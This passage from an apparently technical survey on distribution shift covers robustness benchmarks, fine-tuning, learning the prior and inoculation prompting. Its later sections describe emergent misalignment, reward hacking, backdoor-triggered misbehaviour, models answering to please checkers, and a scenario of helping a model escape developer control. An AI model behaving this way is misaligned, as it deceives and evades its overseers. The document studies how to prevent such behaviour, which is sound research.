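LAION-C also tests extrapolation, but by distorting pictures in ways that are rare in web collections. The earlier discussion of augmentation covered networks trained on these distortions. Li and colleagues also tested networks that had not trained on them, and 19 people who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

| | Average accuracy on the six distortions |
|---|---|
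| EVA-G, the best network | 67.5% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9% |
| Best person | 55.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |

The gap between the ResNet-50 and the best networks is hard to explain by coverage alone, because the networks also differ in size and design. BEiT-v2-L, a large network trained only on ImageNet, scored 47.7%, while a smaller network pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of broad data.

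High accuracy also does not show that a network relies on the object. The strongest version of the sticker distortion covers about 92% of the object, yet some networks still classify these pictures correctly, probably from the background that remains visible. Li and colleagues describe this as a possible shortcut. It works because the stickers leave the relation between object and background unchanged. A designer who expects that relation to break would want a network that relies on the object instead, and a good score on LAION-C would not show whether it does.

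The CLIP paper similarly warns that a zero-shot model can use any misleading pattern that its pretraining data share with the test set, although it cannot learn patterns peculiar to ImageNet without training on ImageNet.

### Why more data may not help

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, offer a geometric argument about when more data help. Suppose the training data come from k sources with distributions P₁ to P_k. The convex hull of the sources is the set of all their mixtures. If the test distribution Q is one of these mixtures, with shares α₁ to α_k, then for any model f

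R_Q(f) = α₁R_{P₁}(f) + … + α_kR_{P_k}(f).

If the test distribution Q is a mixture of the pretraining sources, a model with low error on every source also has low error on Q, even if nobody knows the mixture's proportions. If Q is not such a mixture, the error bound needs an extra term for Q's distance from the set of mixtures, and more examples from the same sources do not reduce that term.

For example, suppose 5% of the husky pictures in one collection show the dog on grass, compared with 15% in another. Any mixture of the two has between 5% and 15% on grass, so a test set with 50% lies outside the hull. Reweighting could still help, because both collections contain some huskies on grass.

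Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish birds from cats in upright pictures and pictures rotated by 60°. As they added training pictures, the error fell for small test rotations but not steadily for large ones. Blur gave a similar result. When they trained networks on drawings and sketches, the error on infographics fell only slightly with more data and stayed high. But when they trained on one photo collection and tested on another, more data helped consistently.

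The hull argument explains these results only loosely. More data helped at 30°, which is also outside the hull because a mixture of upright pictures and pictures rotated by 60° contains nothing at 30°. The network's bias toward smooth rules probably let it interpolate to 30°. An engineer can't predict from the hull alone how far such interpolation will extend.

### How diverse do training tasks have to be?

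Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, might reduce the need to anticipate a shift, since a user could supply examples of the new task after deployment. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested how varied the training tasks must be for this to work.

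In their experiments, a task is a direction w in ten-dimensional space. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, is given up to 50 pairs of inputs x and outputs y = w·x, and predicts the output for the last input. Training tasks all lie within an angle φ of one fixed direction, while test tasks can point in any direction.

When φ was below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks within the training range but poorly outside it. Above about 120°, they did well in every direction, including the opposite one. With random noise in the outputs, the change came at about 135°. When trained on too few different tasks, the transformers fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even within the same range.

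In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a fixed direction, and more than 99% within 135°, so the transformers needed training tasks from nearly the whole space before they worked everywhere. They did extrapolate, since the most distant test tasks were still about 60° from the nearest training task when φ was 120°. But every task was a linear function, so the test tasks differed from the training tasks in direction and not in functional form.

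When there was no shift, the specialised transformers needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about w. An ideal Bayesian learner that gave zero probability to tasks outside the training range would never have chosen such a task. The transformers could choose one only because they did not learn the restriction to that range exactly.

### Losing robustness by fine-tuning

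Designers often adapt a pretrained model to their own labelled data, and this can reduce its robustness. In the CLIP paper, fitting a new final classifier on ImageNet raised accuracy there by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, but rose on a test set made in nearly the same way as ImageNet.

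The two-feature example from the section on regularisation shows how this can happen. The label is x₁, and x₂ equals x₁ in training but −x₁ at test. Suppose pretraining produces the model 0.8x₁, which ignores x₂. Its squared error is 0.04x₁² in both training and test. Gradient descent on the training data then raises both coefficients equally until the model is 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂. The training error is now zero, but the model still predicts 0.8x₁ at test, so its test error has not improved.

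If x₂ is three times as large, it has more influence on the updates. Fine-tuning then gives 0.82x₁ + 0.06x₂, which predicts only 0.64x₁ at test. The squared test error rises from 0.04x₁² to about 0.13x₁². A designer who knows that x₂ will become unreliable can update only the coefficient of x₁ and reach zero error in both cases.

Fine-tuning the whole network also makes CLIP models less robust, a finding that *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) attributes to Kumar and colleagues (2022), among others. In its own measurements, the fine-tuned models were less robust than the zero-shot ones but still clearly more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning.

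Fine-tuning in the CLIP experiment fitted only a final classifier and left the pretrained network frozen, but the new classifier can still give too much weight to features that are useful only on the fine-tuning data. Using fewer labelled examples preserved more of CLIP's robustness but gave lower accuracy on ImageNet.

Preserving robustness during fine-tuning was still an active research problem in 2025. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) evaluates fine-tuned models on their new task, on shifted versions of it and on ten other classification data sets. The last test matters because a model can improve on one task and its variants while losing the general abilities that made pretraining useful.

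### Broadening the training set on purpose

A designer who knows roughly where a model will be used can add training examples from that setting. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes this for AI systems that may later face much more consequential decisions than those in training. The post compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from familiar angles, is close to the training data. If the training forks all had three or five tines, a fork with four is a harder test, and a network that passes it must have learned that a fork is something with tines and a handle. A network trained on forks with three to five tines is quite likely to get one with six wrong. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, is even further from the training data.

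The proposal is to broaden the training data in two ways. It would add new kinds of decision, such as whether a model should help a user copy it out of its developer's control when the user argues that this would prevent a disaster. It would also vary details that should not matter, such as the wording, length and setting of a request. Most training would still cover everyday use, with a small share for unusual cases.

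The experiments with photographs and renditions give this idea some support. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8% and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. This worked because the added images were renditions. Another 13 million photographs would probably have improved accuracy on renditions much less. In the noise experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on eight distortions failed on a kind of noise that was not among them. Choosing which data to add therefore uses knowledge of the shift.

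A very broad collection can make that decision unnecessary if it happens to include the right cases. Nobody has to foresee huskies on grass to collect a billion web pictures that include them. But to check whether the collection is broad enough for a particular deployment, someone has to know what to look for, which is easier for photographs of dogs than for decisions that no AI system has yet faced.

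New examples also need correct labels. The fork network's designer has to decide whether an object with two tines is a fork, and similar decisions about an AI system's conduct are harder. The post warns that added training could backfire if it conflicts with the rest of the system's training. For example, a system trained mainly to seek power and then briefly trained to describe itself as a helpful assistant might later conclude that the description is false. The post leaves open how much broader training would help and notes that little research has directly tested its effect on alignment.

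## Can human beliefs about the shift be built into training?

Most people can tell at once which of the two husky rules is more plausible. The methods so far use such beliefs indirectly, through background labels, edited photographs or a choice of extra data. In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", which puts them into the training objective itself. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains and criticises the idea. Beth Barnes's post on imitative generalisation, the source of the husky example, gives a simplified account of it.

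### A text that people can believe and use

Let D be a set of labelled examples and D* a set of questions from a different distribution. In Christiano's example, D contains forecasting questions from recent years with their outcomes, and D* contains questions about the coming years. If someone fits a network to D and applies it to D*, its answers depend on its implicit prior, such as a preference for small weights. This prior may be nothing like the beliefs of a person who had studied D.

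If D and D* are both small, a person can study D and answer the questions in D* without any machine learning. If only D* is large, people can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn to imitate them and answer the rest. If D is also too large for anyone to study, people need a summary of what it teaches. Christiano calls this summary Z. It could be a few pages of assumptions, estimates and rules of thumb, which people take as true when they answer. The aim is to find the Z that maximises

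log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over the examples in D. Prior(Z) is how probable a person finds the text before seeing D, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepts the text gives to the correct label y. The best text is therefore both believable and useful for predicting D.

The search would need far more judgements than people could make, so two networks learn to imitate people's judgements. One predicts how plausible a person would find a text Z, and the other predicts how a person would answer a question given Z. The second network trains only on people's answers, never on the correct labels in D, so anything learned from D has to be in Z. After the search, people use the chosen Z to label a sample of D*, and a network learns to label the rest.

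In the husky example, suppose the labellers are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds. One candidate text states the dog rule and another states the white-pixel rule. If both predict the labels in D equally well, the prior favours the text with the dog rule, and a labeller who has read that text will answer "husky" for a husky on grass. The method relies on the general belief that a breed name refers to the dog, so nobody has to predict that the background will change.

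The prior, however, contributes a fixed number of bits, while the second term grows with the size of D. Snow is easier to recognise than a breed, so the white-pixel text might lead to slightly better predictions on D. The text with the lowest total is selected. The numbers in the table are made up.

| Background text | Bits for the prior | Probability given to each correct label | Total bits, 1,000 photographs | Total bits, 2,000 photographs |
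|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the dog | 20 | 0.98 | 49.1 | 78.3 |
| White pixels mean "husky" | 40 | 0.99 | 54.5 | 69.0 |
| Describes the dog, and notes that huskies in the old collection are always on snow | 30 | 0.99 | 44.5 | 59.0 |

With 2,000 photographs, the white-pixel text beats the plain description of the dog. The third text beats the white-pixel text with any number of photographs, because it fits equally well and is more plausible. People who read it also know not to expect snow in other collections, if someone tells them which collection a photograph came from. The search therefore has to consider texts that explain why the shortcut works in D.

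### How the network avoids the shift

People, rather than a network, apply what they learned from D to D*. The final network learns from a random sample of D* and labels the rest, so the guarantee for matching distributions applies. The networks that guide the search also need new human judgements as the search moves to new kinds of text.

This requires unlabelled test inputs and labellers whose beliefs suit the task. For example, labellers who expect shape to matter more than colour would do well on one of the two sets of coloured digits and badly on the other.

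Christiano was mainly concerned with a different shift, from questions whose answers people can check to questions whose answers they cannot. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that an AI model could give accurate answers or whatever answers will look best to the people checking. When people can check reliably, the two policies give the same answers. They differ only on the other questions, so this shift too is defined only relative to the test distribution. Christiano argues that the second policy may be much simpler, in which case a preference for simplicity would make things worse by favouring it. Z is meant to give people enough of what the model has learned that they can themselves answer the questions they could not otherwise check.

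### Objections to learning the prior

One objection is that the imitating network also has a strange prior, so the problem has only moved. Christiano answers that this matters much less when people can label as many random examples from D* as the network needs. But the guarantee covers only average performance. Suppose people answer N questions for training and the network then answers 10N more. If each of the network's answers has a 1 in 10N chance of being disastrous, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% during training and 63% afterwards. Christiano agrees that rare failures need a separate solution, but argues that the scheme still helps because without it nobody would know which answers were right.

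Finding a good Z may also be much harder than fitting a network to D, since gradient descent does not work directly on text. People could suggest texts, or changes to a text, and a network could learn to imitate their suggestions. This is an open research problem.

A third objection is that the answers can only be as good as those of a person with some notes. Someone who had practised on D for years might do better, and so might an ordinary network. Christiano therefore suggests that Z could be as large as a library, with AI models helping people use it. The models could split a question into smaller ones or debate the answer, citing short passages from Z. This makes answering a question easier, since the answer may depend on only a small part of Z, but judging whether the whole library is plausible is harder. People could compare two versions that differ in one place instead of putting a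 number on the library's plausibility, but claims in different parts of the library can still interact.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes mentions protein folding, and even a dog breed is easier to show than to describe. She suggests that Z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A note could mislabel a snow detector as a husky detector without making the predictions on D any worse. A person might notice the mistake by seeing that the detector ignores ears, tails and fur.

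According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano later came to think that Z would have to resemble the structure of the ordinary network, and Irving wrote in 2022 that Z would probably end up being the network's weights. People would then have to understand a large neural network well enough to judge its plausibility and reason with it, which is roughly the goal of interpretability research. The same post quotes Barnes as saying she knew of no version that seemed likely to work.

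### Naming the unwanted pattern in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting, a simpler method for language models, also uses text to account for a pattern in the training data. It trains the model on prompts that include an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction at test time. Two groups developed the method independently and published papers with the same main title in October 2025.

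*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a known shift. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this correlation. The training prompts stated the pattern, for example "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by training on the correlated data. Prompts that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. Telling the model only at test time to ignore the ambience category made little difference.

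In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a case with no exceptions in the training data. They fine-tuned models on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, then tested them on general questions. The table shows how often versions of Qwen2.5-7B used one trait without the other. The test prompt asked for concise answers and mentioned neither trait.

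| Instruction during training | Capitals, in English | Spanish, without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None about either trait | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The answers were the same in all three training sets, so one sentence determined which trait carried over to new questions. The test prompt also mattered, because without the request to be concise, the model inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English only 35% of the time.

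Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to how surprising the training answers are to the model. A model that has just read an instruction to speak Spanish already gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training does little to change its general tendency to speak Spanish. Capital letters are not part of the instruction, so the model still has to learn to use them.

They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. For example, models trained to write insecure code may start to promote anti-human views. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on three data sets. The models still wrote insecure code, so the instruction limited how far the behaviour spread but did not stop them from learning it. According to *Inoculation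 Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues report a 75–90% reduction in misalignment caused by reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a task) in production reinforcement learning.

### Which instructions work?

Wichers and colleagues give a simple model of the method. Let T₀ be how strongly the model shows a trait before training with an ordinary prompt, let T_s be the same with the inoculation instruction, and let T* be the level in the training data. After training with the instruction, the level under an ordinary prompt is about

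T₀ + k(T* − T_s),

where k measures how well the change carries over from one prompt to the other. In their tests k was usually close to 1.

Suppose an unwanted trait starts at 10 on a scale of 100, and its level in the training data is 80. Ordinary training raises it to 80. If the instruction already raises it to 70, training adds only 10, and the trait ends at 20. A wanted trait that starts at 20 and has a level of 90 in the data still reaches 90 if the instruction does not affect it. But if the instruction also raises the wanted trait to 60, training adds only 30, and that trait ends at 50.

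Training GPT-4.1 mini with an instruction to be brief stopped it from learning brevity, but it still learned to be playful. An instruction to be playful stopped it from learning playfulness and, as a side effect, empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be more empathetic. The instruction therefore has to elicit the unwanted trait without also eliciting the wanted one.

The formula also suggests choosing the instruction that brings out the most unwanted behaviour before training. Unlike most ways of choosing settings discussed so far, this needs no test labels. Across instructions, the amount of unwanted behaviour before training correlated with the final result at 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and at 0.57 to 0.69 in three other cases. The measure failed for a base model that did not follow instructions, because no instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training.

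The exact wording of the instruction can matter a lot, and not always in the way a person would expect from its meaning. In an experiment on agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Tan and colleagues found that calling the assistant "malicious" worked better than calling it "evil". In another of their tests, a model learned a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by a model that had that preference. Telling the model during training that it hated owls prevented this, but telling it that it loved birds did not.

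Inoculating against an unwanted behaviour that the data doesn't contain seems to do little harm. When Wichers and colleagues tried this, performance on the main tasks did not fall significantly, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. In preliminary experiments, inoculation's protection seemed to weaken with longer training in two of their four settings, perhaps because the model gradually comes to respond to the instruction differently.

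### Unwanted behaviour can return

The unwanted behaviour can reappear when a test prompt resembles the training prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested inoculation on three data sets and found that it prevented misalignment on standard questions. But the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning in the training data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

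They found the same problem when they added ordinary data instead of an instruction. After fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. A designer who tests only with standard questions would conclude that the ordinary data had prevented the misalignment.

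Riché and colleagues tried to avoid these triggers by replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first train an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait, then freeze it and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns the main task. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

This also works for traits that no instruction can bring out. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher that the model could not use on request. The aim was to teach the model French but not the cipher. The adapters prevented it from learning the cipher, but inoculation prompting did not. The basic version also produced fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting. Averaged over nine experiments, adapters gave the best observed trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one,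 but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how large the advantage is.

Several papers from September 2026 test other ways of giving the model the same information:

- *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents to make it believe that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended the belief even in debates, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment. Prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable did.
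- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the context in which the model should misbehave. Prompts containing related cues, such as a mention of "quarantine mode", still increased misalignment after fine-tuning on risky advice.
- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a more selective form of inoculation prompting narrows the triggers and preserves wanted traits.

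The first result is that a model can state a belief and argue for it without the belief controlling what it learns from later training. Any plan to build human beliefs into a model could fail for this reason.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach to inoculation. Inoculation supplies the unwanted concept during training, while ablation removes it. A person first identifies directions in the network's internal signals that represent concepts the task should not depend on. If h is an internal signal and v is such a direction, with length 1, training replaces h with

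h − (v·h)v.

The later layers then receive nothing along v, so they cannot learn to rely on v during training. The designer turns the ablation off afterwards.

The earlier fine-tuning example shows how the two approaches can differ. Pretraining produced the model 0.8x₁, and the label is x₁. The second feature, x₂, equals 3x₁ in training and −3x₁ at test. Suppose inoculation supplies the missing 0.2x₁ from x₂ during training, and ablation removes x₂ completely.

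| Training | Prediction at test | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.64x₁ | 0.13x₁² |
| Inoculation | 0.80x₁ | 0.04x₁² |
| Ablation of x₂ | 1.00x₁ | 0 |
| Ablation of x₁ by mistake | −0.20x₁ | 1.44x₁² |

Inoculation prevents the damage but leaves no training error from which the model could learn more about x₁. Similarly, an instruction that huskies are always on snow could account for every husky label in the training data, so training would not teach the model what a husky looks like. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, by contrast, the instruction accounted for only one of two separate parts of the answer. Ablation makes the model predict from x₁ alone, which is ideal if the person has chosen the right direction and harmful otherwise.

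Ablation did less well in the comparison by Riché and colleagues, which used real networks. On average over their nine experiments, it gave worse trade-offs than the adapters. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting in the three experiments where instructions could not bring out the unwanted trait. One likely difficulty is that the training answers in these experiments contain the unwanted trait. Even with one internal representation of misalignment removed, the model may learn another way to reproduce the harmful advice in those answers.

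### How does this compare with labelling groups?

A pretrained language model can often connect the name of an unstable feature to the feature itself, which an algorithm that works only on pixels and breed labels cannot do. A single sentence naming the feature can therefore sometimes replace thousands of group labels.

| Method | What a person supplies | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | The unstable feature's value for each labelled example | Some examples in which the feature misleads |
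| Learning the prior | Judgements of plausibility, and answers to a sample of test questions | A workable way to search for Z |
| Inoculation prompting | A sentence that describes the unwanted trait | A model that shows the trait when asked |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the unwanted trait | A model that can learn the trait from them |
| Concept ablation | A choice of internal directions | A model that represents the concept separately |

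All of these methods except learning the prior require someone to know in advance which feature or trait is unwanted. This is roughly the same knowledge that group labels provide, in a different form. Inoculation does not always require the designer to know which examples show the trait. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code that appeared only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. They prevented the trigger from causing wider misalignment by mentioning "an unusual token" in every training prompt, without identifying the token or the affected examples. But when half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, they added an instruction about Spanish only to the Spanish half, which requires a label for each example.

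The main restaurant experiment also had something like group labels, because each prompt listed the topics the review mentioned. Wichers and colleagues repeated the experiment without these lists and with food as the misleading topic, and inoculation still did significantly better than the other methods they tried.

Group labels make the result easier to check. If the labelled data contain some waterbirds on land, the designer can measure accuracy on them before deployment. A sentence about the background doesn't provide such a test. If every training example follows the unwanted pattern, the designer can measure how strongly the sentence affects the model before training begins, but can't tell whether the trained model still relies on the pattern without examples that break it.
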